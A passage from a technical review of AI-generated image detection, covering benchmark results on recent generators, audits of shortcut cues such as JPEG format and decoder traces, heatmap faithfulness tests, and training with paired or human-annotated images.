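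The pattern fits the default-label explanation, since compression can erase the fingerprint a detector looks for. It would also fit a detector that had learned to associate JPEG traces with real photographs, and the AIGIBench results cannot separate the two explanations. One older detector, CNNSpot, instead caught more generated pictures after compression, 17.2% compared with 11.6% before.

How a detector prepares an image can matter as much as damage done elsewhere. Most networks need an input of fixed size, so a program must crop or resize each picture first. When Li and colleagues tested SAFE, it labelled 96.8% of real pictures correctly after cropping but only 63.3% after resizing. Its accuracy on generated pictures hardly changed, at 63.0% with cropping and 66.5% with resizing. Resizing therefore made SAFE more likely to label real photographs as generated, the opposite of what the default-label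 explanation would suggest.

### Generators released in 2025 and 2026

*DailyBench* (Jiang, Tang et al., 2026) tested 16 published detectors, using their developers' released weights, on real photographs and pictures from seven recent generators, including two commercial systems from 2026, GPT-Image 2 and Nano Banana 2. Detectors with a balanced accuracy of 91–96% on GenImage, a benchmark of older generators, scored 52–79% on the new pictures. The detector UnivFD caught none of the pictures from the two commercial generators and less than 3% of those from each of the others.

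Most of the detectors tended to label images "real", but some, including LOTA and Effort, did not. LOTA correctly labelled about 90% of the generated images but only 8% of the real ones, because it labelled most images "generated". Effort correctly labelled about 39% of the real photographs.

Local edits were harder still. When the generators removed or replaced an object in a real photograph, or filled in part of it, average balanced accuracy for the 16 detectors ranged from 50% to 71%. Jiang and colleagues then retrained most of the detectors on real photographs and pictures from Qwen-Image. The detector LTD improved from 56.0% to 92.8% on fully generated pictures, but only from 53.3% to 60.6% on edits. The retrained LTD was still unreliable on pictures collected from the web, averaging 59.7% across eight sets. Lowering the JPEG quality from 75 to 50 also cut its accuracy on the fully generated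 set from 93.4% to 78.3%.

In *AIGI-26*, the most recent of these benchmarks, Ding, Wang and colleagues (November 2026) matched 126,600 pictures from 26 generators, 14 from 2025 and 12 from 2026, with as many real photographs of similar subjects. They ran 15 detectors with their released weights. Accuracy ranged from 38.8% to 55.4%, where guessing would give 50%, and SAFE, AIDE and BSF each caught at most 0.2% of the generated pictures. No detector's average precision exceeded 59.2%. Moving the threshold would have helped little, because the scores barely separated real from generated pictures.

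The new generators may not be the only reason for the collapse. Ding and colleagues resaved every picture as a JPEG to keep detectors from relying on file format, but in AIGIBench, JPEG compression alone had already reduced SAFE's recall to zero and its average precision to about 50%. Testing the same pictures before and after compression would show how much of the collapse comes from the generators. Other evidence suggests that newer generators do not necessarily cause a collapse. In *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), four label-only detectors retrained on the same data had mean AUCs between 0.82 and 0.92 over 33 generators, and between 0.82 and 0.89 over the 14 newest.

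Retraining on just 5% of the AIGI-26 pictures raised the accuracy of both AIDE and LTD to 87.1%, though SAFE reached only 57.9%. Ding and colleagues then tested the retrained detectors on DailyBench, where the errors shifted to real photographs. LTD caught 94.0% of the generated pictures, but its accuracy on real photographs fell from 76.4% on AIGI-26 to 9.9%, and AIDE's fell from 86.1% to 20.7%.

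Both benchmarks took their real photographs from the same large web collection, LAION-Aesthetics, but Jiang and colleagues kept only those with a high predicted aesthetic score and at least 512 pixels on the shorter side. Either this selection or some difference in processing was enough to make LTD and AIDE classify most of their photographs as generated. Detectors trained on older generators therefore often, but not always, label unfamiliar images as real. The label depends on the detector and its training data.

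A network that ranks images poorly can still hold useful information. In *FiSeR*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 detector on a dataset called WildFake. Its AUC was 0.64 on Chameleon, a set of photographs and highly realistic generated pictures. The AUC rose to 0.92 when they kept the network's internal features and replaced only the final classification step, using ten labelled Chameleon pictures of each class. The features still separated the two classes fairly well, but the original final layer had combined them in a way that no longer worked. Like correcting a threshold, this repair needs labelled pictures from the new source.

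### What an average conceals

A detector can have a fairly high average accuracy across generators and still miss almost all the images from some of them. SAFE had the highest mean accuracy in AIGIBench, 79.9%. It detected 99.8% of images from FLUX.1-dev and 97.0% from Imagen 3, but only 1.8% from DALL-E 3, 8.5% from AI-art websites, and 1.1% of face swaps made with SimSwap. In DailyBench, the detector ForgeLens flagged 98.9% of the GPT-Image 2 images and none of the Nano Banana 2 images, although Jiang and colleagues had relatively few images from either system.

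Averaging across subjects and styles can hide failures in the same way. The five art detectors' average recall on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was 76% for images in the style of Japanese ukiyo-e prints but 34% for Realism. Realism is also the style closest to photography, where a missed image could do more harm. Someone checking a single image usually doesn't know which generator made it or how many times a platform has compressed it, so the lowest figures may be more relevant than the mean.

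Benchmarks also make it hard to tell why accuracy falls, because they usually change several things together. SynthCLIC and CNNSpot differ in their generators, photographs, subjects and image sizes. *GenSyn10* comes closest to changing the generator alone, but its pictures are tiny and it has only one unfamiliar generator. A more informative design would test old and new generators, each with and without compression, against the same real photographs. If accuracy fell only in the compressed sets, developers would know to work on compression before collecting pictures from more generators. To identify which cue had failed, researchers would still have to alter particular cues in a picture and measure how the score changes.

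## Audits of the cues that label-only detectors rely on

An audit changes a cue that the detector may rely on and checks whether its output changes. If the suspected cue is file format, the auditor can save every image in the same way. To test whether a detector responds to an edited region, the auditor can restore the original pixels around it. An auditor with no particular cue in mind can use a heatmap to find a candidate, then test it by blurring the highlighted area. Any of these changes may alter more than the intended cue, so an audit needs controls.

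### Equalising file format

Many datasets store real photographs as JPEGs and generated pictures as PNGs. Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Fake or JPEG?*, found this pattern in GenImage and, with small variations, in five other datasets. When they compressed GenImage's generated pictures, detectors trained on the dataset began to label them real. The detectors may have learned to associate JPEG traces with photographs, or compression may have removed the generators' artefacts. The same two explanations are possible for the results of the compression tests in AIGIBench.

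To separate the effect of JPEG compression itself from the loss of generator artefacts, the researchers tested a detector on uncompressed photographs of faces, which contain no such artefacts. It labelled 80.5% of them real. After light compression (JPEG quality 95), it labelled 94.8% real, and at quality 60, all of them. They then retrained their networks on real and generated pictures with the same JPEG quality and similar sizes. Average accuracy over GenImage's eight generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for one type of network and from 74.1% to 85.8% for another, although the new training set was less than a quarter as large.

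Ricker, Fischer and Quiring (2026), in *BIAS-ID*, turned this kind of test into a general measure. They subtract a picture's original score from its score after a change such as compression, then average the differences separately for real and generated pictures. If the change only destroys useful traces, they expect the two groups' average scores to move towards 0.5 from opposite sides. If both move in the same direction, the detector associates the change itself with one class.

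The measure was tested on three detectors, two of which had a known shortcut. The first was trained on compressed photographs and uncompressed generated pictures. Compressing the test pictures lowered its scores by an average of 0.49 for photographs and 0.57 for generated pictures. The second was trained with the compression reversed, and compressing the test pictures raised its scores for both classes. The third was trained with random compression of both classes, and its average scores changed by less than 0.1. An ordinary robustness test, which compresses all the test pictures equally and reports accuracy, gave similar results for the two biased detectors although their biases were opposite.

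Among six published detectors, AIDE and SPAI gave lower scores to both real and synthetic images as JPEG compression increased. AIDE's average accuracy rose on one dataset as its scores fell. All six detectors showed some bias across compression, resizing, rotation and conversion to greyscale.

Lost artefacts can look like bias on this measure. If a detector labels images "real" by default, compression that removes a generator's artefacts will lower the scores of generated pictures towards 0, while the scores of real photographs stay near 0. The two averages then no longer cancel, even if the training files were perfectly matched. A shift in the scores of real photographs is therefore better evidence of a format shortcut than a shift in the scores of generated pictures alone.

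Standardising the file format of only one class can also leave format as a cue. Kuturin and colleagues trained a detector of forged product-review photographs on a dataset of 169,751 real pictures, which came as WebP files, and 16,776 pictures from ten generators, which they stored as JPEGs. No product appeared in both the training and test sets. The detector's area under the precision–recall curve, a measure similar to average precision, was 0.9999, where random scores would give about 0.09. When the researchers re-encoded the generated test pictures as WebP, the score fell to 0.7254. Five public detectors changed by at most 0.07 on the same files, which suggests that re-encoding had not destroyed much evidence, although these detectors performed poorly on the data even before re-encoding.

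The researchers first tried retraining the detector on generated pictures re-encoded as WebP, leaving the real ones untouched. The retrained detector scored 0.9976 on test pictures prepared in the same way. But on generated pictures in their original JPEG format, its median score was 0.0004, and it caught only 24.7% of them. It had apparently learned to recognise the WebP encoder the researchers used.

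The successful repair put both classes through the same final resizing and WebP compression. On files in their original formats, this raised the area under the curve by an average of 0.176 compared with one-sided re-encoding. Some traces of the files' earlier processing remained. Using 44 hand-designed statistics that respond to compression, the classes could still be separated with a score of 0.71, where chance was 0.25. When the researchers saved test pictures in eight different ways, a third of the pictures received different labels depending on the method.

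### Restoring the pixels around an edit

Nebioglu and colleagues audited a cue that comes from generation itself, the trace that a latent diffusion model's decoder leaves across a whole photograph even when the edit covers only one region. Stable Diffusion 1.4's encoder reduces the 786,432 colour values in a 512-by-512 photograph to 16,384 numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from those numbers.

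When the encoder compresses a photograph, random sensor noise is lost. A decoder trained to minimise squared error replaces the noise with something close to an average, which is smoother. The unedited area looks almost the same, but its spectrum, the balance between coarse and fine detail, has shifted. Passing photographs through the encoder and decoder without editing them reproduced 97.3% of the shift measured outside edited regions.

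The Inpainting Exchange test keeps the generated region and copies the original pixels back everywhere else. A detector that responds to the new content should still flag the result. The researchers made 30,000 sets, each containing a photograph, a standard edit and the exchanged version, and saved all the pictures through the same JPEG routine. About half the edits covered less than 5% of the picture. The table gives results for five of the 16 systems they tested, including the commercial services Hive Moderation and Sightengine.

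| Detector | Accuracy, standard edits | Accuracy, after exchange | Standard edits caught | Exchanged edits caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corvi2023 | 94.2% | 55.4% | 89.0% | 11.4% |
| Sightengine | 92.6% | 55.5% | 86.2% | 12.0% |
| Hive Moderation | 91.4% | 54.8% | 83.4% | 10.2% |
| C2P-CLIP | 69.6% | 56.2% | 66.0% | 38.1% |
| UnivFD | 55.2% | 55.0% | 15.9% | 15.4% |

Systems that were better at catching standard edits tended to lose more accuracy. UnivFD lost almost none because it had caught few edits to begin with. Corvi2023's AUC fell from 0.989 to 0.519, so moving the threshold would not have restored its accuracy.

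The exchange might have confused detectors in some other way, for instance by creating a seam around the edit or an unnatural mixture of original and decoded pixels. To check, the researchers varied the generated content, the decoded background and the seam separately.

| Picture | Share that Corvi2023 labelled generated |
|---|---|
| Original photograph | 1% |
| Photograph passed through the encoder and decoder, with no edit | 91% |
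| Standard edit | 89% |
| Standard edit with the original pixels restored inside the edited region | 88% |
| Standard edit with the original pixels restored outside it (the exchange) | 11% |
| Edit by RePaint, a diffusion model that uses no encoder or decoder | 10% |

Removing the decoded background changed the result, while removing all the generated content had little effect. The fourth picture also has a seam, so a seam alone does not make Corvi2023 label a picture real. Softening the seam in exchanged pictures also made little difference.

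Corvi2023 was somewhat sensitive to generated content, since it was about 75% accurate when given only the edited region, both before and after the exchange. In a full image, the evidence from that region evidently had too little influence to affect most of its classifications.

Nebioglu and colleagues call the decoder's trace a shortcut. That is fair for edited photographs, because the trace does not show what changed, and a photograph can acquire it without containing anything new. In a fully generated picture from a latent diffusion model, however, the decoder produced every pixel, so its trace is evidence of generation. The audit therefore shows that these detectors' accuracy on edits depends on software leaving the decoded background in place, not that they are wrong about fully generated pictures. Some common tools restore the original background, and Corvi2023 was 58.1% accurate on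 edits made with Photoshop's Generative Fill.

### Checking heatmaps by deletion

Unlike the exchange audit, a heatmap requires no initial hypothesis about the cue, but the region it highlights may not have influenced the verdict. Kuturin and colleagues tested this by blurring patches of a picture in the order that a heatmap ranked them and measuring the average fall in the logit. They repeated this with a random map of the same picture. A heatmap passed if blurring its top patches lowered the logit more than blurring random ones and the 95% interval for the difference excluded zero.

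Of 17 maps compared with a random one, 12 passed on 200 locally edited photographs, but only eight passed on 60 fully generated pictures. Two of the 17, a blob in the centre of the picture and an outline of its edges, were made without the detector. The methods with the largest margins cover parts of a picture and record how the output changes, which is slow; one took 45 seconds per picture. None of the three Grad-CAM variants passed on either set. The samples are too small to prove that their maps are uninformative, but the result is a reason to distrust an untested Grad-CAM overlay.

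The result also depended on the detector. For the detector that had apparently learned to recognise the researchers' encoder, no map did better than the random map on edited photographs. That detector labelled 96 of 100 such photographs real, so there was little response for a map to explain.

*The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) identifies a related problem with deletion tests on deepfake detectors. Scores near 0 or 1 hardly move, so if blurring halves a logit from 8 to 4, for example, the score falls only from 0.9997 to 0.982. Kuturin and colleagues avoided this by measuring logits. Using a measure designed to withstand the problem, *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* found that heatmaps were more faithful when the detector was more competent. If that holds generally, heatmaps will be least reliable on unfamiliar pictures, where a person checking the verdict most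 needs them.

A map can mark the edited region without being faithful. Kuturin and colleagues used average precision to score how well each map separated edited pixels from the rest. The centre blob scored 0.462, nearly the same as the best map, because edits tend to be near the middle of a picture, but it failed the deletion test. A map made by covering one patch at a time passed that test easily but scored only 0.256 on average precision. The reference regions were imprecise because they marked where someone had asked for an edit. For one editing model, a median of 34.5% of the changed area lay outside them.

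Passing the deletion test is still weak evidence of cause. Blurring removes fine detail across a patch and produces a picture unlike any in the training data, so the score may fall for reasons unrelated to what a person sees there. In an earlier run, Kuturin and colleagues replaced patches with a flat average colour instead of blurring them, which changed whether one family of maps did better or worse than random. They do not claim to have found a faithful explanation.

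Even a faithful heatmap does not identify the cue that the detector used. If it correctly showed that a patch containing a hand influenced the score, a reader would naturally suspect the fingers, but the detector might have used compression traces in that patch.

### Pairing real and generated training pictures

These audits suggest that detectors can be fixed without marked regions by matching each generated training picture to a real one in content, size and processing. A detector then cannot separate the classes by those properties and has to use other differences.

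Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues (2024), in *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*, built a detector called B-Free on this principle. They gave each of 51,517 photographs to Stable Diffusion 2.1's editing model with an empty edit region, which regenerated the same scene. The model also replaced an object in each photograph, either with another of the same kind or with something different. For every regenerated or edited picture, they added a copy with the original background restored, the same operation as Inpainting Exchange, giving six generated pictures per photograph. The researchers knew where the edits were, but they trained the detector only on the labels "real" and "generated".

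The comparison kept the network the same and varied how the generated pictures were made. The table shows averages over ten test sets, seven from other generators and three from social networks, and separate results for the generator FLUX.

| Generated training pictures | Mean AUC | Mean balanced accuracy | Balanced accuracy on FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made from text descriptions of the photographs | 0.935 | 61.9% | 51.5% |
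| Photographs passed through an encoder and decoder | 0.946 | 80.7% | 64.0% |
| Photographs regenerated by the diffusion model | 0.947 | 81.4% | 59.4% |
| Regenerated, plus replacements with similar objects | 0.980 | 92.2% | 87.5% |
| Full B-Free training | 0.993 | 96.4% | 92.3% |

Closer pairing raised balanced accuracy by nearly 20 points but barely changed the AUC. The detector trained on pictures generated from text already ranked most generated pictures above real ones, but it scored many generated pictures below the 0.5 threshold. Pairing mainly corrected the scores relative to this threshold, without using any samples from the new generators. Adding replaced objects also improved the ranking. Standard ways of mixing training pictures together did not have the same benefit and reduced balanced accuracy to 78.6%.

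B-Free's data also helped a different detector, RINE. The version trained on GAN images had a balanced accuracy of 65.0% on these test sets, and retraining the same design on B-Free's data raised this to 83.2%.

Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable*, argue that such pairs still differ in file format and fine detail. JPEG compression has removed fine detail from most photographs, and a decoder puts some back. The detector SAFE flagged 93% of photographs that had merely passed through an encoder and decoder, but far fewer once the researchers removed a small part of the finest detail. Their method, Dual Data Alignment, makes each generated training picture in three steps:

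1. Pass a photograph through the encoder and decoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1, without running the diffusion model.
2. Split both versions into components from coarse to fine, and replace the finest components of the decoded version with those of the photograph.
3. Blend the result with the photograph, pixel by pixel, in a randomly chosen proportion.

The final picture is r × photograph + (1 − r) × decoded version, where r is the random proportion. It keeps a weakened trace of the decoder but has the photograph's content, size and fine detail.

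Chen and colleagues trained the same network with and without the second and third steps. Adding these steps raised average balanced accuracy from 86.2% to 95.5% on a version of GenImage whose generated pictures were compressed to match the real ones, and from 85.2% to 94.6% on Synthbuster, a set of pictures from nine generators. Accuracy on Chameleon, the set of highly realistic pictures, rose from 62.8% to 74.3%, and recall on FLUX rose from 64.0% to 87.0%.

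The Synthbuster results suggest why alignment helped. For eight of the nine generators, balanced accuracy was about 86% without the extra steps and about 95% with them. All nine are tested against the same real photographs, so the uniform results probably mean that both detectors caught nearly every picture from those eight generators and differed in their false alarms. If recall was 100%, the false-alarm rate fell from about 28% to 9%. Synthbuster's photographs are uncompressed and rich in fine detail, so a detector that had learned to associate such detail with generation would flag them as synthetic.

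This seems to conflict with Nebioglu and colleagues' finding that decoding removes fine variation. Both can be true if a decoder smooths away the noise in a clean photograph but adds detail to one that has lost it through compression. In that case, the amount of fine detail is an unreliable cue, because decoding can lower or raise it depending on whether compression had already removed detail from the photograph.

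The exchange audit shows that both repaired detectors still rely on cues that the exchange removes. Both were over 97% accurate on standard edits, but after the exchange, accuracy fell to 58.4% for the detector trained with Dual Data Alignment and 81.1% for B-Free. The first detector had learned from pictures in which a decoder had processed the whole frame, and the exchange removes most of the trace this leaves. B-Free probably did better because its training included pictures with restored backgrounds.

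Even B-Free caught only 51% of exchanged edits that covered less than 5% of the picture, compared with 95% of standard edits of that size. It flagged only about 3% of real photographs, so its balanced accuracy on these small exchanged edits was about 74%, although Nebioglu and colleagues describe the 51% as chance level. Further training on exchanged pictures raised its overall accuracy on them to 84.7%, but lowered its accuracy on standard edits from 97.4% to 84.2%. On exchanged edits from FLUX, which was not in the training data, it reached only 61.2%.

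A detector trained on paired pictures cannot learn artefacts that are absent from the generated ones. Guillaro and colleagues expect B-Free to fail on generators that work completely differently from Stable Diffusion. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) calls the limitation that remains after alignment "artifact bias" and adds a second type of paired picture, made with a GAN.

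The detectors made these gains on unseen generators using labels alone. If a detector trained on marks beats one trained on mismatched files, the reason may be that its files were better matched.

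## Controlled experiments that add localised evidence to training

A fair test of marking evidence in training images compares detectors of the same design trained on the same images with and without the marks, and ideally also with meaningless marks as a control.

### Early experiments on faces

Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2021) ran this comparison on faces in *CYBORG*. They showed pairs of faces, one real and one synthetic, to 363 people and asked them to tell the two apart and highlight the regions that supported their choice. They kept only the highlights from correct answers, about 69% of the total, which left 1,821 marked pictures, about half of them real.

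Half of the training loss was the usual classification loss, and half was the squared difference between the human highlights and a class activation map, a forerunner of Grad-CAM that is quick enough to compute at every step. The researchers trained four network designs ten times each and tested them on 600,000 faces from six GANs. Adding the highlights raised the AUC of all four designs more than training on seven times as many pictures did. Automatic outlines of the face also helped, but less, so some of the benefit probably came from steering the networks away from the background.

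The gains did not always make a detector usable. Adding the highlights to CNNSpot's training raised its AUC from 0.554 to 0.591, which is still close to chance. The training data also included faces from StyleGAN2, one of the six GANs, although the paper describes all six as withheld.

*Training Better Deep Learning Models Using Human Saliency* (2024) reports that *CYBORG*'s approach also helped with iris scans and chest X-rays, where label-only training needed 2.4 and 6.1 times as much data to match it. *Divisive Decisions* (2025) reports a further gain from supervising the difference between a network's heatmaps for the two classes. The detection experiments in this line of work use face pictures, which are more regular than whole scenes because the eyes and mouth are always in roughly the same place.

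### The X-AIGD dataset

Xiao and colleagues built their dataset, X-AIGD, from whole scenes. They collected captions for 4,000 photographs. Some of the captions already existed, and two multimodal language models generated the rest. Thirteen generators each produced a picture from every caption, for a total of 52,000. Twelve of the generators are diffusion models, including FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, and one is autoregressive. All of them date from 2024 or earlier. Each generated picture has a real counterpart with similar content.

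The researchers selected 200 pictures from each of five generators for training and 200 from each of the 13 for testing. After they excluded unrealistic pictures, 3,035 marked ones remained. In three rounds of marking, each new annotator looked at the existing marks and added whatever was missing. The researchers kept all the marks without requiring agreement, which put completeness ahead of consensus. The masks cover 18,202 flaws in seven categories, and more than half are distorted edges or shapes.

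The annotators marked many flaws even in pictures from the better generators, including 976 in at most 200 pictures from FLUX.1-dev, or about five per picture. This weakens the objection that annotators would find nothing to describe in modern pictures, at least for generators of that period. But the annotators knew that every picture was generated and did not annotate any real photographs, so it is unclear how many flaws they would have marked in real ones. Three other people rated a sample of the marks and were confident about most of them but disputed some.

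### An audit of seven detectors

Xiao and colleagues used these masks to check whether published label-only detectors respond to visible flaws. They made a heatmap of each detector's evidence for "generated", kept the areas above half strength, and measured their overlap with all the marked flaws in the picture.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy | Recall | IoU of heatmap and marked flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
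| DRCT-ConvB | 82.5% | 74.8% | 0.090 |
| CoDE | 76.5% | 57.2% | 0.029 |
| Gram-Net | 62.7% | 95.0% | 0.058 |
| DRCT-CLIP | 53.0% | 71.4% | 0.007 |
| FatFormer | 52.1% | 16.3% | 0.005 |
| UnivFD | 50.2% | 1.0% | 0.004 |
| CNNSpot | 48.6% | 5.6% | 0.009 |

On their own, these overlaps are weak evidence. Four of the seven detectors performed close to chance, so there was little successful detection for their heatmaps to explain. None of the Grad-CAM maps that Kuturin and colleagues tested passed the deletion test. We would also need the overlap of a random map to judge how low 0.090 is. The results for DRCT-ConvB and CoDE are the most informative, because those detectors worked fairly well while their heatmaps mostly missed the flaws.

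A second test, which did not use heatmaps, checked whether the detectors were more accurate on pictures with more visible flaws, as they should be if they rely on those flaws. Accuracy did not rise significantly with the share of the picture annotators had marked as flawed, and the detectors were not consistently better on flawed pictures than on pictures with no marked flaw. Two automatic measures of image quality gave the same result. Together, the two tests make it likely that these detectors relied mainly on something other than the flaws the annotators saw.

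### Learning to find flaws alongside the verdict

The next experiment tested whether a network would use visible flaws to classify pictures if it had to learn to find them. Xiao and colleagues trained a Swin Transformer in four ways. The label-only version learned just to separate real from generated pictures. The joint version had a second output that marked flaws pixel by pixel, and both outputs used the same internal features. The other two versions learned to mark flaws first and to classify pictures afterwards. In one, the researchers retrained the whole network for classification. In the other, called a linear probe, they froze the network and trained only a single layer on top, so the classification had to use features learned for finding flaws.

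| Training | Balanced accuracy | Recall | IoU of verdict heatmap and marked flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 89.3% | 85.8% | 0.088 |
| Labels and flaws jointly | 89.1% | 92.0% | 0.048 |
| Flaws first, then whole network retrained | 89.9% | 91.6% | 0.069 |
| Flaws first, then linear probe | 82.1% | 73.9% | 0.063 |

Joint training left accuracy unchanged. The network did learn to find flaws, since the masks from its second output had an IoU of 0.273 with the annotators' masks. But the heatmap for its verdict overlapped the flaws less than the label-only version's heatmap did. Apparently, the shared features supported both tasks without making the verdict depend on the flaws. A joint detector like this could correctly mark a flawed hand for a user even if the hand had little effect on its verdict.

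Xiao and colleagues see a limited benefit in the F1 score, which rose from 90.2% to 92.3% with joint training. The balanced accuracies suggest a less favourable reading, since they imply that the false-alarm rate roughly doubled, from about 7% to 14%, as recall rose. The test set has nearly twice as many generated pictures as real ones, so a detector can raise its F1 by labelling more pictures as generated. A lower threshold might have produced a similar gain in the label-only version.

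The linear probe's lower recall is harder to interpret. It could mean that flaw features alone are not enough, but freezing a network limits its performance regardless of what it learned beforehand. A fairer comparison would use the same network, frozen after unrelated training.

Differences in file format may also have hidden a benefit of localised evidence. Most of the real pictures were JPEGs and the generated ones were PNGs, and the researchers applied random JPEG compression only to the generated pictures during training. Kuturin and colleagues found that compressing only one class can leave a cue that detectors can use. All four versions used the same files, so this would not favour any of them, but a network that can use an easy cue is less likely to learn to use flaws.

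The network was also much better at some kinds of flaw than others. For each kind, the table shows how many flaws the annotators marked, what share of the marked pixels the joint version found (pixel recall), and what share of the pixels it flagged were correct (pixel precision).

| Category | Example | Flaws marked | Pixel recall | Pixel precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges and shapes | Warped outline | 10,277 | 55.6% | 29.8% |
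| Semantics | Malformed animal | 3,139 | 25.5% | 17.9% |
| Symbols | Distorted letters | 1,980 | 52.3% | 43.3% |
| Textures | Unnatural surface | 1,751 | 15.6% | 14.9% |
| Common sense | Implausible combination of objects | 459 | 2.2% | 7.4% |
| Physics | Wrong reflection | 299 | 0.8% | 3.4% |
| Colour | Inconsistent colour | 297 | 5.4% | 8.4% |

The network found distorted letters but missed spelling mistakes, and it sometimes marked legible text as flawed. It also tended to mark horses whether or not they had flaws. Marks can convey only the part of an annotator's knowledge that a network can learn, which here was mostly local distortion.

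In a preliminary experiment, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned a multimodal language model, Qwen2.5-VL 7B, with the same kinds of reward used for *FakeXplain*, which Ji and colleagues also compared with label-only training. The F1 score for finding flaws in symbols rose from 18.8% to 31.5%, but it stayed at or below 3.2% in every other category, including common sense and physics, where a multimodal language model might be expected to do better.

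Real photographs also matter when training with localised evidence. LEGION, a published model that marks and describes flaws, was trained only on generated pictures. When Xiao and colleagues tested it on real and generated pictures, it reported at least one flaw in every picture.

### Aligning attention with marked flaws

Since a second output did not change what the verdict relied on, Xiao and colleagues put the marks into the loss for the verdict itself. They used DINOv2, a network that had learned general visual features from unlabelled pictures. It is a transformer, which divides a picture into patches and computes attention weights that control how much each patch contributes to the next layer. Combining these weights across layers, and scaling them by how much they affect the verdict, gives a heatmap with one value between 0 and 1 per patch. The alignment loss compares it with the human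 marks:

L_align = (1/hw) Σ W(i,j) · [A_cls(i,j) − A_art(i,j)]²

The picture has h rows and w columns of patches, and the sum runs over all of them. A_cls(i,j) is the heatmap's value for the patch in row i and column j. A_art(i,j) is the share of that patch's pixels that annotators marked as flawed, which is 0 everywhere in a real photograph. W(i,j) is 1 for a patch that contains a marked flaw and λ, a number from 0 to 1, for a flaw-free patch. The total loss is

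L = L_BCE + β · L_align

where L_BCE is the usual classification loss and β, set to 0.1, controls how much alignment matters.

Suppose a picture has four patches and a flaw fills 80% of the first. The heatmap values are 0.2, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.1, so the network attends mostly to the second patch, which is clean. The squared differences between these values and the flawed fraction of each patch are 0.36, 0.36, 0.01 and 0.01. With λ = 1, the alignment loss is 0.74/4 = 0.185, and attending to the second patch adds as much to it as neglecting the first. With λ = 0.4, the loss is 0.128. With λ = 0, it is 0.09, and attention to clean patches no longer adds to the loss, though neglecting the flaw still does.

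The weight λ therefore sets how strongly training discourages the detector from relying on traces that people cannot see. Xiao and colleagues chose it separately for each run, using unmarked pictures from the five training generators. Moderate values of 0.4 or 0.6 gave the highest F1 scores. The researchers argue that a larger λ lowers recall because it steers the detector away from invisible traces and towards flaws it often fails to find. The theoretical objection to strict marks predicts this loss of recall.

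### Results on other datasets

The researchers tested the aligned detector on three other collections: Synthbuster, Chameleon and the evaluation set of Community Forensics. They compared it with a label-only version of the same network and with several controls. In one control, the marks outlined the most prominent object in the picture, which a separate program had identified. They then repeated the experiment with LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones, and added two more controls, one using random regions and the other using the largest object or area without a marked flaw.

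Each cell gives accuracy and then F1, both in per cent.

| Training | Marks | Synthbuster | Chameleon | Community Forensics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | None | 69.1 / 55.9 | 71.4 / 62.7 | 69.7 / 58.2 |
| All weights | Prominent object | 71.2 / 60.7 | 68.4 / 58.3 | 69.2 / 59.7 |
| All weights | Flaws | 72.1 / 63.2 | 71.2 / 63.5 | 69.8 / 61.4 |
| LoRA | None | 71.2 / 60.6 | 68.0 / 68.2 | 72.1 / 63.6 |
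| LoRA | Random region | 69.7 / 57.6 | 66.6 / 67.3 | 72.3 / 64.1 |
| LoRA | Flaw-free region | 70.6 / 60.3 | 65.6 / 66.4 | 71.5 / 63.1 |
| LoRA | Prominent object | 71.4 / 61.8 | 66.0 / 66.5 | 72.4 / 64.5 |
| LoRA | Flaws | 71.8 / 62.3 | 68.7 / 68.8 | 73.7 / 66.5 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that alignment "significantly enhances" generalisation across datasets, but their abstract says only that it can increase it. The results fit the abstract's claim better. In the first experiment, accuracy rose by 3.0 points on Synthbuster, fell by 0.2 on Chameleon and rose by 0.1 on Community Forensics. These are averages over ten runs, but without the spread between runs, we can't tell whether the smaller differences are due to chance.

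F1 improved more, by 7.3, 0.8 and 3.2 points. As with joint training, part of this may come from labelling more pictures as generated. If the Community Forensics test had equal numbers of real and generated pictures, the averages imply that recall rose from about 42% to 48% while false alarms rose from about 3% to 8%. That change can help a detector that misses too many generated pictures, but a lower threshold can also produce it without any marks. AUC would show whether the aligned detector ranks pictures better.

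The prominent-object control accounts for much of the best result, which was on Synthbuster. There it raised accuracy by 2.1 points, compared with 3.0 for the flaw marks, and F1 by 4.8 points, compared with 7.3. On Chameleon, however, the control lowered accuracy by 3.0 points, while the flaw marks barely lowered it.

The LoRA experiment is better evidence for human marks, though its gains in accuracy were only 0.6, 0.7 and 1.6 points. Flaw marks were the best option on all three datasets, and random regions were worse than no marks on two of them. If the benefit had come only from an extra training task, random regions should have helped too. The annotators' knowledge of flaws therefore seems to have mattered, but in both experiments it added only about one point of accuracy on average.

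Matching real and synthetic training files more closely has improved detection far more than adding marks has. Chen and colleagues' Dual Data Alignment raised balanced accuracy on Synthbuster by 9.4 points without any marks. The comparison is rough because the detectors and training sets differ, and the X-AIGD experiment used at most 1,000 marked pictures for training. A larger marked set might help more but would be expensive to collect.

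Alignment had a clearer effect on the heatmap. Its IoU with the marked flaws rose from 0.005 to 0.140, and the detector's attention shifted towards limbs and complex textures. Training rewarded almost exactly this, so the rise shows that the method works as designed. It does not show that a flaw in the highlighted region determines the detector's verdict.

### Patch evidence without human marks

Detectors can also use local evidence without annotators supplying it. In *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe MDMF, a detector that compares patches of a picture with patches of real photographs and learns from labels alone. They use patches because, they argue, averaging dilutes sparse defects. In their model, a defect is equally likely to push a patch's features in one direction or its opposite, so defects in different patches tend to cancel out when a network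 averages them. With K patches, averaging before measuring the defects makes the difference between real and generated pictures about K times smaller.

MDMF works in three steps:

1. A frozen DINOv2 network converts the picture into 49 patches, each described by 1,024 numbers.
2. A small trained network reduces each patch to a single score, so the picture becomes a list of 49 scores.
3. The detector compares this list with those of 3,000 real reference photographs.

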